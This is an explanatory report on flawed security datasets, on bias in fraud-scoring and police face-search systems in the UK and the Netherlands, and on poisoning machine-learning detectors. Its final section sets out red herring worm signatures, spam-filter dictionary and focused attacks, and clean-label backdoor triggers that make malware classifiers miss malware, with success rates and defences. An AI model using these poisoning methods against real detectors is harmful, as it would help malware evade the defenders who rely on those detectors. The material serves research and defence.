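Near copies may be less of a problem for ordinary feature lists than for pictures. In the malware set MOTIF, 19.7% of the pictures had a near copy, compared with 2.2% of the feature lists calculated from the same files. Models trained on the feature lists lost no accuracy when the near copies were removed.

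Turning files into pictures also created a shortcut. The number of bytes in each row of the picture is an arbitrary choice. When Larson and Leach trained a model at one width and tested it at another, accuracy fell by an average of 20.5 points on Dumpware10, one of the two benchmarks where copies had made no significant difference. The bytes were identical, so the model had learned something about the layout. A company that always used the same width would not run into the errors this shortcut caused.

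### Attacks staged in a laboratory

Recordings of real network traffic contain private information, so most public intrusion datasets come from laboratories where researchers stage the attacks. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) compared 89 public datasets released up to 2023 and described their common flaws. Laboratory networks are simpler than real ones, and some staged attacks would not achieve their aim. Dataset builders often label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses of the machines involved, which produces labelling errors. Many datasets also lack a fixed split between training and test data, so each research team makes its own and the results are hard to compare. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. They explain how inflated scores and wrong decisions could arise, but they do not measure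 either.

The last case study by Arp and colleagues shows how easy a staged attack can be to spot. They examined a two-hour recording of Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices, spreading through a network of three PCs and nine other devices. All normal activity seemed to stop when the attack began. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a simple rule based only on the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6% of the malicious packets. Kitsune, a detector built from 13 neural networks, caught 88.2% at the same rate. Success on this recording is therefore weak evidence of how well either method would work on a busy network.

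In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) tested several possible shortcuts separately. The dataset they used contains 3.6 million flows from a laboratory network of connected devices. Each flow summarizes the traffic between two devices. In six of the seven attack types, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. Each attack type also has its own recording period, so a model can learn a lot about the label from the date alone.

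Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four sets of features. They kept every recording session entirely in either the training set or the test set. The scores below are percentages and average the F1 for attacks with the F1 for harmless traffic:

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Without device addresses | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
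| Traffic behaviour only | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 90.6 |

LightGBM scored close to perfectly when it was given timestamps. Its decision trees can pick out the days when attacks took place, whereas a linear model can only treat later times as more or less suspicious overall. The effect was greatest for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker's machine poses as another device to intercept its traffic. LightGBM caught 35.7% of these flows from behaviour alone and 99.5% with timestamps. The higher score is inflated because a real attack would come on a new date. Keeping recording sessions apart did not prevent this.

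The other differences are less certain. Removing device addresses changed almost nothing, and scores rose only when Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and protocol details. That suggests those features had misled the models on new recordings, but the improvement was smaller than the six to eight points by which most scores in the first three rows varied between three random splits.

An average can also hide a complete failure. DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through regular, ordinary-looking lookups of internet addresses, accounted for only 1,611 flows. Three of the models caught 27.8% of them with all the features, and none caught any from behaviour alone. Roy and Minu argue that the models had memorised the attacker's address. If so, they would systematically miss the same attack from another machine. But the comparison removed ports and protocol details along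 with the addresses, so it does not prove that the models relied on the address.

Roy and Minu also tried the common practice of splitting flows at random, which puts parts of the same recording in both training and test sets. This raised LightGBM's recall by up to 14 points, but false alarms also rose, so in most cases the combined score barely changed or fell. Reporting only recall would have made the results look better.

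Encryption may make models more dependent on such details, because it hides the traffic's content and leaves only headers and timing. According to *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), the timestamps in packet headers can identify a mobile app in one dataset but become useless when devices randomise them or turn them off.

Differences in test design may also explain why published comparisons of intrusion detectors disagree. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes one study where a random forest beat two kinds of neural network by 99.9% to 98%, and others where different neural networks came first. The studies differ in design choices that can shift a score by more than these small margins. Le concludes that benchmark accuracy is not a stable estimate of performance in a company.

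### What malware detectors rely on

Two recent studies examined which parts of a file influence trained malware detectors. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) looks at MalConv and BBDNN, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into a program, leave unused gaps between the sections of a file. These gaps contain no information about what the program does, so a detector should ignore them.

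Perasso and colleagues applied a feature attribution method to 210 malicious and 210 harmless Windows files. For MalConv, the gaps received 26% of the attribution in harmless files and 9% in malware. For BBDNN, they received 41% in harmless files and 11% in malware. The program's code received the largest share in every case, at roughly half.

The networks may have learned to associate large gaps with harmless software, but the shares measure only the strength of an influence, not its direction. All the harmless files came from the system folder of one Windows installation, so they may share a style that other harmless software lacks. Perasso and colleagues did not test whether changing the gaps changed the verdicts. Their study reveals a possible shortcut but does not show that it inflated a score or caused a wrong decision.

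*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) examines packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs. Software companies pack programs to protect their code, but malware authors also use packing to hide malicious code. In many datasets, malware is packed more often than harmless software, so a detector may learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. To test this, Mohammed and Zhang made six datasets, each with 4,396 packed malicious files and the same number of harmless files. The share of harmless files that were packed ranged from 0% in the first dataset to 100% in the last. They then trained a small decision tree to imitate each detector and examined the features the tree used.

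When no harmless file was packed, the most important feature was usually a short string that a common compiler leaves in ordinary code. It appeared in 3,018 harmless files and fewer than 400 malicious ones. Once some harmless files were packed, that difference weakened, and the detectors began to rely on fragments of digital certificates, which were also far more common in harmless files. Including packed harmless files had therefore moved the detectors from one shortcut to another. Certificates remained important even when every file was packed, and a second type of model showed much the same pattern.

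Whether a certificate is a shortcut depends partly on the detector's purpose. Many legitimate companies sign their software, so a signature is some evidence that a program is legitimate, although it doesn't show what the program does. Mohammed and Zhang tested each detector on files with the same mix as its training data, and none of their datasets contained unpacked malware. Their results show what the detectors relied on, but not how often this would cause errors on other mixes of files. A small firm's unsigned installer would lack the feature that counted most in a file's favour, but Mohammed and Zhang did not measure whether such programs set off more false alarms.

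## When do skewed features lead to unequal treatment of people?

Skewed features can make a malware detector wrongly block programs from small software firms. In a model that assesses people, the same kind of error can delay a benefit payment, freeze a bank account or lead police to question the wrong person. Organisations use such models to score claims and payments for fraud, match faces against police photographs, and flag unusual logins or employees who may be stealing data. Official records and press reports give no sign that an attacker was involved in the cases below. The unequal treatment came from ordinary choices about features, labels and thresholds, although an attacker could also try to cause it deliberately.

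### Features that stand in for a group

A model that never receives anyone's nationality can still treat migrants differently if it uses a proxy, a feature that stands in for nationality, language, income or some other trait. Suppose 1,000 long-settled residents and 1,000 recent arrivals apply for a benefit, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The model flags everyone whose bank account is less than six months old. That describes 60% of the fraudsters in both groups, but only 10% of honest settled residents and 40% of honest recent arrivals:

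| Group | Fraudulent claims | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-settled | 50 | 30 | 950 | 95 |
| Recently arrived | 50 | 30 | 950 | 380 |

Recall is the same for both groups, but the false-positive rate is 10% for settled residents and 40% for recent arrivals, so the equalised odds difference is 0.30. Investigators would find fraud in 24% of the flagged claims from settled residents and 7% of those from recent arrivals. Unlike the web address of an app store, which is a pure shortcut, the age of a bank account helps predict fraud within each group, because fraudsters are more likely to have a new account. Training is therefore likely to give it weight.

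Account and insider-risk alerts can also lead to unequal treatment. A bank that treats logins from abroad as suspicious will lock out customers with family overseas more often than those who never travel. An employer's software that scores file access outside office hours as risky will raise more alerts about night-shift workers.

In Rotterdam, a model scored welfare recipients for fraud risk, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed its scores. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes how limited Dutch and appearing shy to a social worker both counted against people. Language skill is a proxy for being a migrant. It might also predict honest mistakes on forms, which a model will treat as fraud if its training labels do not separate the two.

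### Outcomes known only for the people investigated

A fraud model learns from past cases, but an agency usually knows the outcome only for people it investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Fraud by people nobody checked is missing from the data or, worse, recorded as honest behaviour. A bank has a similar problem with the payments it blocks, since it may never learn which were genuine.

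When an agency uses earlier results to decide where to check next, a gap in checking between districts can sustain itself. If 5% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, an agency that makes 800 checks in the first and 200 in the second will find about 40 and 10 cases. If it divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to cases found, the split stays at 80/20 for as long as it follows that rule, and each round's results seem to confirm the split. If it instead sends every check to the district with more cases, it collects no data from the second district that could correct the mistake.

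The proportional rule also amplifies small real differences. Suppose the true fraud rate is 6% in the first district and still 5% in the second. The ratio of checks between them rises by a fifth each round, from 4 to 1 at the start to about 25 to 1 after ten rounds. The first district then gets 96% of the checks, although its fraud rate is only one percentage point higher.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn with one colour of ball for each district. The colour of the ball drawn decides where officers go, and if they discover a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the true crime rates differ, even slightly, nearly all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate. When the rates are equal, the starting mix of balls and early luck determine each district's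 long-run share of patrols. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discoveries from places that officers visit often. In the first example above, the agency would count each case from the first district with probability 0.2 and each case from the second with probability 0.8. It would then record about eight cases from each, which correctly suggests that fraud is equally common in both. Dividing cases by checks would also show that both districts have a 5% rate. Both methods need some checks to continue everywhere, which an agency can guarantee by choosing a share of its checks at random.

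### Benefit advances in the United Kingdom

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, an early payment that they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the model uses characteristics of the claim and learns from the outcomes of past requests. An employee reviews every request that the model classifies as high risk and decides whether to pay. DWP says it withholds further details of the data and the type of model because publishing them could help fraudsters.

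DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances. It includes at most one request per claimant. It compares how often the model referred each group's requests to staff and how often staff then rejected them. The department counts a rejection as a correct referral. All figures are ratios to a comparison group: people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants, or people who reported no illness. The last column multiplies the two published ratios to show how often a group's scored requests were both referred and rejected, relative to the comparison group.

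| Group | Referred | Referral correct | Referred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

People aged 55 to 65 show the same pattern as the recent arrivals in the bank-account example. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but a much smaller share of their referrals were correct. The department concedes that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups. The figure of 49 for people over 65 is less reliable because they made up only 0.1% of the data and qualify for the benefit only in unusual circumstances.

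The share of referrals that were correct was practically the same for non-UK and UK nationals, but the burden was not equal. The model referred requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, so their requests were also more than twice as likely to be referred and then approved by staff.

The department judged the result for couples "good" because both ratios are below 1, but that check ignores how far apart the ratios are. The model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, but the share of referrals that staff rejected was only about a quarter as large for couples. By that measure, referrals of couples were about as inaccurate as referrals of people over 65.

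Selective labels limit what the last column can show. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 were 1.6 times as likely as those from the comparison group to be referred by the model and then rejected. Some of that excess may come from the model referring more of their requests, since staff can reject a request this way only after a referral. A rejection is also an employee's judgement, not proof of fraud. DWP does send staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, but it has published only an overall result from this exercise, that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random selection. Breaking the sample down by group could help show how much fraud the model misses in each. The published ratios do not include a false-positive or false-negative rate for any group.

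DWP explains the gaps by saying that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest ones from a particular group. If so, the model refers honest people because their circumstances resemble those that fraudsters claim, even though nobody meant to poison it. DWP also says that staff don't see the risk score or know that a model made the referral, and that a referral typically delays an approved request by one day. It found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it.

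Nationality itself does not seem to be a feature. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, examined confidential data and closed its inquiry in August 2026. The IMA accepts in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. The higher referral rate for non-UK nationals must then come from other features. These may be proxies for nationality or may reflect real differences in fraudulent requests, and nobody outside the department can tell which without the list of features.

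DWP and the campaign group Big Brother Watch also disagree about the groups used in the test. Age was the only legally protected trait DWP could test, because too few of the people its model referred had answered its equality questions. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* treats nationality, relationship status and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. DWP rejects these proxies, partly because couples on a joint claim need not be married and many illnesses are not disabilities in law. Its caution is reasonable, but it leaves race and sex untested.

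The model's benefits look modest. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The department credits its wider set of controls with preventing much more. It has not said what the model cost.

DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) discussed the model's effectiveness with MPs in July 2026. In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Presumably it does not count a check before payment as an investigation. By November it was testing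 another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff are again to make all the decisions.

### Police searches by face

British police can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Face recognition software computes features from the picture, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns photographs that score above a threshold. Skin colour, age and sex can affect those features even though the software has no field for them.

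The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the database's software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, for the Home Office. The test measured the false-positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. At a lower threshold setting, this rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, at some settings, false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for black women as for white women.

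The Home Office said that the problem arose in a limited set of circumstances. But Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, after an earlier review. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

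That drop is a poor measure of what the police lost, because potential matches include false ones, which the change was meant to remove. To measure the loss, the police would have needed to count the correct identifications that disappeared.

An idealised calculation suggests that a higher threshold would bring up far fewer innocent people in searches, but that whether it reduces bias depends on how one measures bias. Suppose that the highest score in each false search follows a bell curve of the same width for black and white people, but with different averages. The published false-positive rates, 5.5% for black people and 0.04% for white people, then put the averages about 1.75 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation would cut the rates to about 0.5% and less than 0.001%, respectively. The gap between them would shrink from more than 5 percentage points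 to about half a point, but the ratio would grow from about 140 to about 700.

Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the report came out, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

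Cognitec responded that the police were using old software. It told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions, up to the current 5.9, are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office said that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", due to enter service in 2026. The new algorithm could still be biased if the test was too small to detect it. If an algorithm makes one false match in 1,000 searches, a test with 1,000 searches per group could easily miss a threefold difference between groups.

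### A correction that moved the bias

In 2021 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that might need further investigation. The city wanted to avoid the failures of earlier welfare models. According to its register entry, Smart Check learned from historical data, used 15 data points about each application and passed flagged applications to an employee. The city also tested it for bias on traits such as age, country of birth and nationality.

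The futurist Mark says in *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that Amsterdam's welfare model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that people can inspect it. None of the 15 features was a sensitive trait, but early versions still flagged migrants and men unfairly. The city responded partly by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

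The city then piloted the revised model on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the model was biased against women, among other groups, and the city scrapped the system. Before the correction, the bias by sex had been against men. MIT Technology Review (2025), which obtained several versions of the algorithm with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

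Reweighting changes how much each past case counts, but those cases are still the ones officials chose to investigate. It can balance a model's errors on those cases without balancing its errors on new applicants, whose circumstances may differ. Adjusting for one trait can also change the errors for another, because the same 15 features carry information about both. The reports don't establish which of these effects caused the reversal in Amsterdam.

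### Are caseworkers any fairer?

Officials who defend such models often argue that people are biased too. A caseworker choosing whom to investigate may rely on an accent or a surname without recording it, but an operator can test a model on thousands of cases and measure its errors by group. The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment as an advantage of its pilot, and DWP mixes random cases into its referrals to guard against bias among staff.

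The argument is sound but incomplete, because models often reproduce the judgements they are supposed to improve on. In Rotterdam, a social worker's impression that someone was shy became a feature. DWP's model learns from staff decisions on past requests. If staff are stricter with one group, the model can learn to refer that group more often, and further rejections will then make its referrals look correct.

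Human review of a model's output can prevent a wrong refusal or arrest, but by then the person has already been through a check that others avoided. Live cameras run by London's Metropolitan Police wrongly identified Shaun Thompson. Officers did not arrest him, but he told Wilding and Boffey that they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

Another alternative to a model is to check everyone. Before DWP introduced its current controls, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. That treated all groups alike in who got checked, but it slowed the process for everyone. The department's figure of 2.9 compares the model with random selection, so it doesn't show whether experienced staff would choose better or more fairly. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigns similar requests to selection by staff or by the model, investigates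 a random sample of the requests that neither picked, and reports the errors for each group.

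## How can an attacker steer a model through its training samples?

The shortcuts described so far arose by accident, but an attacker who supplies training samples can create one on purpose, even without false labels. Filling malware or spam with features unrelated to the harm it does can be enough.

### Red herrings in worm traffic

*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) demonstrated this on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise internet worms, which are programs that spread between computers by exploiting a flaw in their software. Polygraph collected samples of a worm's traffic and produced a signature, a rule for blocking the rest. One of its learners listed every string of bytes that all the samples shared, and blocked only traffic that contained the whole list.

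In a red herring attack, the worm's author adds irrelevant strings so that they end up in the signature, and later copies evade it by leaving some out. In the randomised version, each copy contains each of α irrelevant strings with probability p. A string stays in the signature only if all s samples contain it, so about αpˢ of them survive. A new copy matches the signature only if it happens to contain every survivor. The expected share of new copies that the signature misses is therefore

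F = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

If each of 400 irrelevant strings appears in 99.5% of copies, a signature learned from 100 samples still contains about 242 of them and misses 70% of new copies. In the other version of the attack, every copy starts with all the strings, and the author drops one each time the defenders publish a new signature. This makes each signature useless until the defenders have worked through the whole list.

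Newsome and colleagues tested the randomised version with a real exploit against a web server, and the results matched the formula. They also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines. The defenders stopped it after about 5,000 infections when it used no red herrings, but it infected 305,000 machines with the randomised version and 330,000 with the other. The simulation assumed that each new signature reached every machine instantly, which favoured the defenders.

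Polygraph's Bayes learner added up scores for the strings it found instead of requiring all of them to match. A string scored higher the more often it occurred in worm traffic relative to normal traffic, and the learner set its alarm threshold by counting false alarms on normal traffic. Irrelevant strings that never occur in normal traffic can't shift that threshold, so adding them as red herrings didn't help the attacker.

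Newsome and colleagues describe another attack on the worm detector, called the correlated outlier attack. The attacker picks strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. Those legitimate requests contain all the strings, so they look more like the worm to the detector than the worm does. The defenders must then either block legitimate traffic or miss the worm entirely, and collecting more samples doesn't help. An attacker could also plant the strings in normal traffic before finding a flaw to exploit, so training on old recordings wouldn't prevent the attack.

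As a remedy, Newsome and colleagues recommended watching the vulnerable program while the worm attacks it, to find out which bytes the exploit needs. That would separate features that cause harm from those that merely accompany it.

### Poisoning a spam filter

An attacker can change the weight of a feature by adding training samples, as in a simple spam filter. A naive Bayes filter scores a message by adding up the log-ratios of its words. Each log-ratio compares how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word appears in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 20 of 1,000 legitimate ones, its log-ratio is ln(0.002/0.020) = −2.30, which counts strongly towards legitimate mail.

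An attacker sends 50 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on them. The word now appears in 52 of 1,050 spam messages, and its log-ratio becomes ln(0.0495/0.020) = +0.91. It therefore counts towards spam, although every label is correct and legitimate mail hasn't changed. Nineteen such messages would have been enough to push the log-ratio above zero.

The attack works so well because the word is rare in spam. If the word instead appeared in 200 of the spam messages and 500 of the legitimate ones, the same 50 messages would move its log-ratio only from −0.92 to −0.74.

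Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores words in a similar way. Their dictionary attack aimed to make the filter less accurate overall. They trained it on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added spam messages that each contained about 90,000 common words. When these made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was easier to notice than the 1% figure suggests, because the added messages were so long. At 2% of the training messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other emails combined.

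The focused attack by Nelson and colleagues was a defamation attack on a single email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. The tests covered 20 target emails and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently.

They also tested two defences. The first measured how much each new message harmed a small test filter, and rejected the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because that attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so testing on existing mail didn't reveal the damage. The second defence recalculated the filter's thresholds from the poisoned data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder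 during dictionary attacks, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure".

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

All these attacks have the same mathematical form. The attacker chooses samples, the defender trains on them, and the attacker's success depends on the trained model:

maximise A(θ*) over D′ ∈ P, where θ* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ D′, θ)

D is the clean training data, and D′ is the set of samples the attacker adds. P contains every set the attacker could supply. L is the training error, and θ* is the model parameters that minimise it. A measures what the attacker wants, such as the share of a certain kind of malware that the trained model misses. In a clean-label attack, P contains only sets of correctly labelled samples. If the attacker must submit real files, P also excludes any set with a feature vector that no working file could produce.

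Nelson and colleagues could solve the problem for SpamBayes without searching. They took A to be the expected spam score of the next legitimate email. Adding a word to the attack never lowers that score and doesn't affect the scores of other words. The same optimisation therefore produces two attacks, depending on what the attacker knows about that email. An attacker who knows nothing about it should include every possible word (the dictionary attack), while one who knows its contents needs only the words in it (the focused attack).

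Most models are harder to attack this way, because the attacker has to train a model on a set of samples to find out exactly how good the set is. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. It acknowledges that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, but the assumption gives a worst case, and a real attacker could use similar data instead. The malware attacks described next use rules of thumb to pick promising features and samples instead of solving the full problem.

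### Backdoors with correct labels

Severi and colleagues studied clean-label backdoors that make malware pass as harmless. The attacker plants the trigger in harmless programs, which antivirus products correctly label harmless, and later adds it to malware.

An attacker can use SHAP values to choose the trigger because they show roughly how strongly a model's decision depends on each feature. If a feature's SHAP values are close to zero, it provides little evidence either way, so a few poisoned samples may determine how the model treats it. Strongly negative values mean that the feature already pushes the model's decision towards "harmless", and a trigger can exploit that effect. The method needs only SHAP values, so it works on both tree models and neural networks.

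Severi and colleagues turned these ideas into two strategies. In the independent strategy, the attacker picks the most important features, then gives each a value that is rare or that the model associates with neither class. In the combined strategy, the attacker picks values that point towards "harmless" and occur together in real harmless files. Hundreds or thousands of genuine files may then share the trigger, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

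Every attacker in the study knew which features the model used, and none controlled the labels. Other conditions varied. Some attackers could choose any feature, while others could use only the 17 that a general-purpose tool could change in Windows programs. Some had to work out the trigger on a different model, or with a fifth of the training data. The table shows how much triggered malware the poisoned models still caught, counting only malware that a clean model recognised:

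| Attacker | Model | Poisoned share of training set | Triggered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any features, 8 in the trigger | LightGBM | 1% | under 3% |
| Any features, 32 in the trigger | Neural network | 1% | 5% |
| 17 features, can only query the model | LightGBM | 1% | 45% |
| 17 features, different model, a fifth of the data | LightGBM | 1% | 89% |
| 17 features, different model, a fifth of the data | LightGBM | 4% | about 60% |
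| 30 features of PDF files | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
| 30 features of Android apps | Linear model | 2% | 43% |

The limits on the attacker mattered a great deal. Poisoning even 1% of the 600,000 files in the Windows training set takes 6,000 programs, and the weakest attacker gained little from doing so. But all of these attacks barely changed accuracy on ordinary files, so routine performance checks would not have caught them.

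Severi and colleagues then tried to remove the poisoned files before training. Their defender knew that the attacker would target important features, and searched only the 32 most important ones. The most successful method was Isolation Forest, which looks for samples that are easy to separate from the rest. These are the results for LightGBM, with 6,000 poisoned files and an attacker limited to the 17 features:

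| Trigger values | Malware caught before defence | Malware caught after defence | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Associated with neither class | 56% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Combined strategy | 83% | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation Forest defeated both independent attacks but hardly affected the combined one. However, the combined attack's stealth made it less effective, and the poisoned model caught 83% of triggered malware even without a defence. When Isolation Forest searched all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. Two other methods, one based on clustering and one on the main directions of variation in the data, each removed at least 45,000 clean files. After either one, the LightGBM models caught between 67% and 84% of triggered malware.

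### Why sparse features are easy to poison

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* that the number of training samples sharing the trigger's values matters much more than how strongly a feature is associated with harmless software. If many samples share those values, the model must keep classifying them correctly, so a few poisoned samples can't change much. If almost none do, the model can treat the trigger as harmless without making any new errors. For much the same reason, it was easy to change how the model treated the rare word in the spam example.

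Malware features leave plenty of empty space. A count might range from zero into the thousands although nearly all files have single-digit values. Tian and colleagues looked for such features using the variation ratio,

VR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of samples and f is how many fall in the feature's most common range of values. If 990 of 1,000 files share one range, VR is 0.01, and the other ranges are almost empty.

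Tian and colleagues also chose which harmless programs to poison. If a program looks typically harmless, a model can learn to label it correctly from its other features, without the trigger. They therefore poisoned programs that looked unlike other harmless ones, so that the model would be more likely to rely on the trigger.

They tested the attack on a neural network trained on 600,000 Windows files. The table shows how much triggered malware the network caught after training on 30 poisoned files, or 0.01% of the harmless class, when the trigger had only four features. The first three triggers follow the methods of Severi and colleagues:

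| Trigger values | Before poisoning | Poisoned files resemble malware | Poisoned files unlike other harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards harmless | 43.9% | 74.9% | 55.4% |
| Associated with neither class | 100% | 90.3% | 60.4% |
| Rare | 100% | 85.2% | 48.7% |
| From sparse ranges | 100% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With 16 features from sparse ranges, the network detected only 0.013%. The choice of files clearly helped the first three attacks, but the choice of values mattered much more. A rare value can still lie close to common ones, which may explain why the third trigger did much worse than the last.

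The first trigger fooled the network more than half the time before any poisoning, so it worked partly as an evasion attack. Adding the 30 poisoned files made it less effective. Tian and colleagues found more generally that a single well-chosen file could be enough to create a backdoor, and that adding badly chosen files could weaken one. The number of poisoned samples therefore doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous an attack is.

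Android features offer less empty space because each one only records whether an app has a certain property. With 10 poisoned apps, again about 0.01% of the harmless class, the network caught 53% of malware carrying a four-feature trigger and 0.5% of malware carrying a 32-feature trigger.

These results are for an attacker who has the defender's training data and model. Using other data made little difference as long as the target was still a neural network. But a trigger prepared on a neural network was fairly ineffective against LightGBM, even with thousands of poisoned files. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how tree models build their rules. Severi and colleagues had found LightGBM easier to attack than their neural network, so neither type of model is safer against every trigger.

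### Eight defences and a change to the features

Tian and colleagues tested eight defences, using 30 poisoned Windows files and 100 poisoned Android apps. Without a defence, the networks caught less than 0.1% of triggered malware. Six of the defences change the training data, the training process, the model or its inputs:

| Defence | What it does | Caught, Windows | Caught, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
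| Isolation Forest | Removes unusual samples | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Activation clustering | Removes samples that produce a suspicious response inside the network | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Autoencoder | Replaces each input with a simplified reconstruction | 2.2% | 44.6% |
| DP-SGD | Limits each sample's influence on training and adds noise | 96–100% | 94–97% |
| Neuron pruning | Removes parts of the network that are sensitive to small changes | 0.02% | 0.8% |
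| Adversarial training | Trains on inputs altered to fool the network | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Only DP-SGD worked on both kinds of file, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 86% for Windows and from 98% to about 92% for Android. The other two defences look for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, but it found none of the 16 features that Tian and colleagues had used. MNTD, which trains a second model to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, scored 0.84 for Windows and 0.53 for Android, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

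Many of these methods come from image recognition, where features have a fixed range and a regular structure. Tian and colleagues therefore proposed changing the features themselves to remove sparsely populated ranges of values. For Windows files, they clipped extreme values, divided features with very many values into 100 ranges, and merged any range that held less than 8% of the samples with a neighbouring one. After this change, a few dozen poisoned files no longer created a backdoor, even when the attacker knew about it. With 2,000 poisoned files, the network still caught 41% of malware carrying the trigger.

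Some of the defences also began to work. The autoencoder raised the share caught from 41% to 90%, with 97.7% accuracy on ordinary files. Neural Cleanse recovered six of the 16 trigger features, and further training with 60,000 clean files raised the share caught to 97%. Isolation Forest reached 96%, but it discarded about 206,000 harmless files, more than two-thirds of the total.

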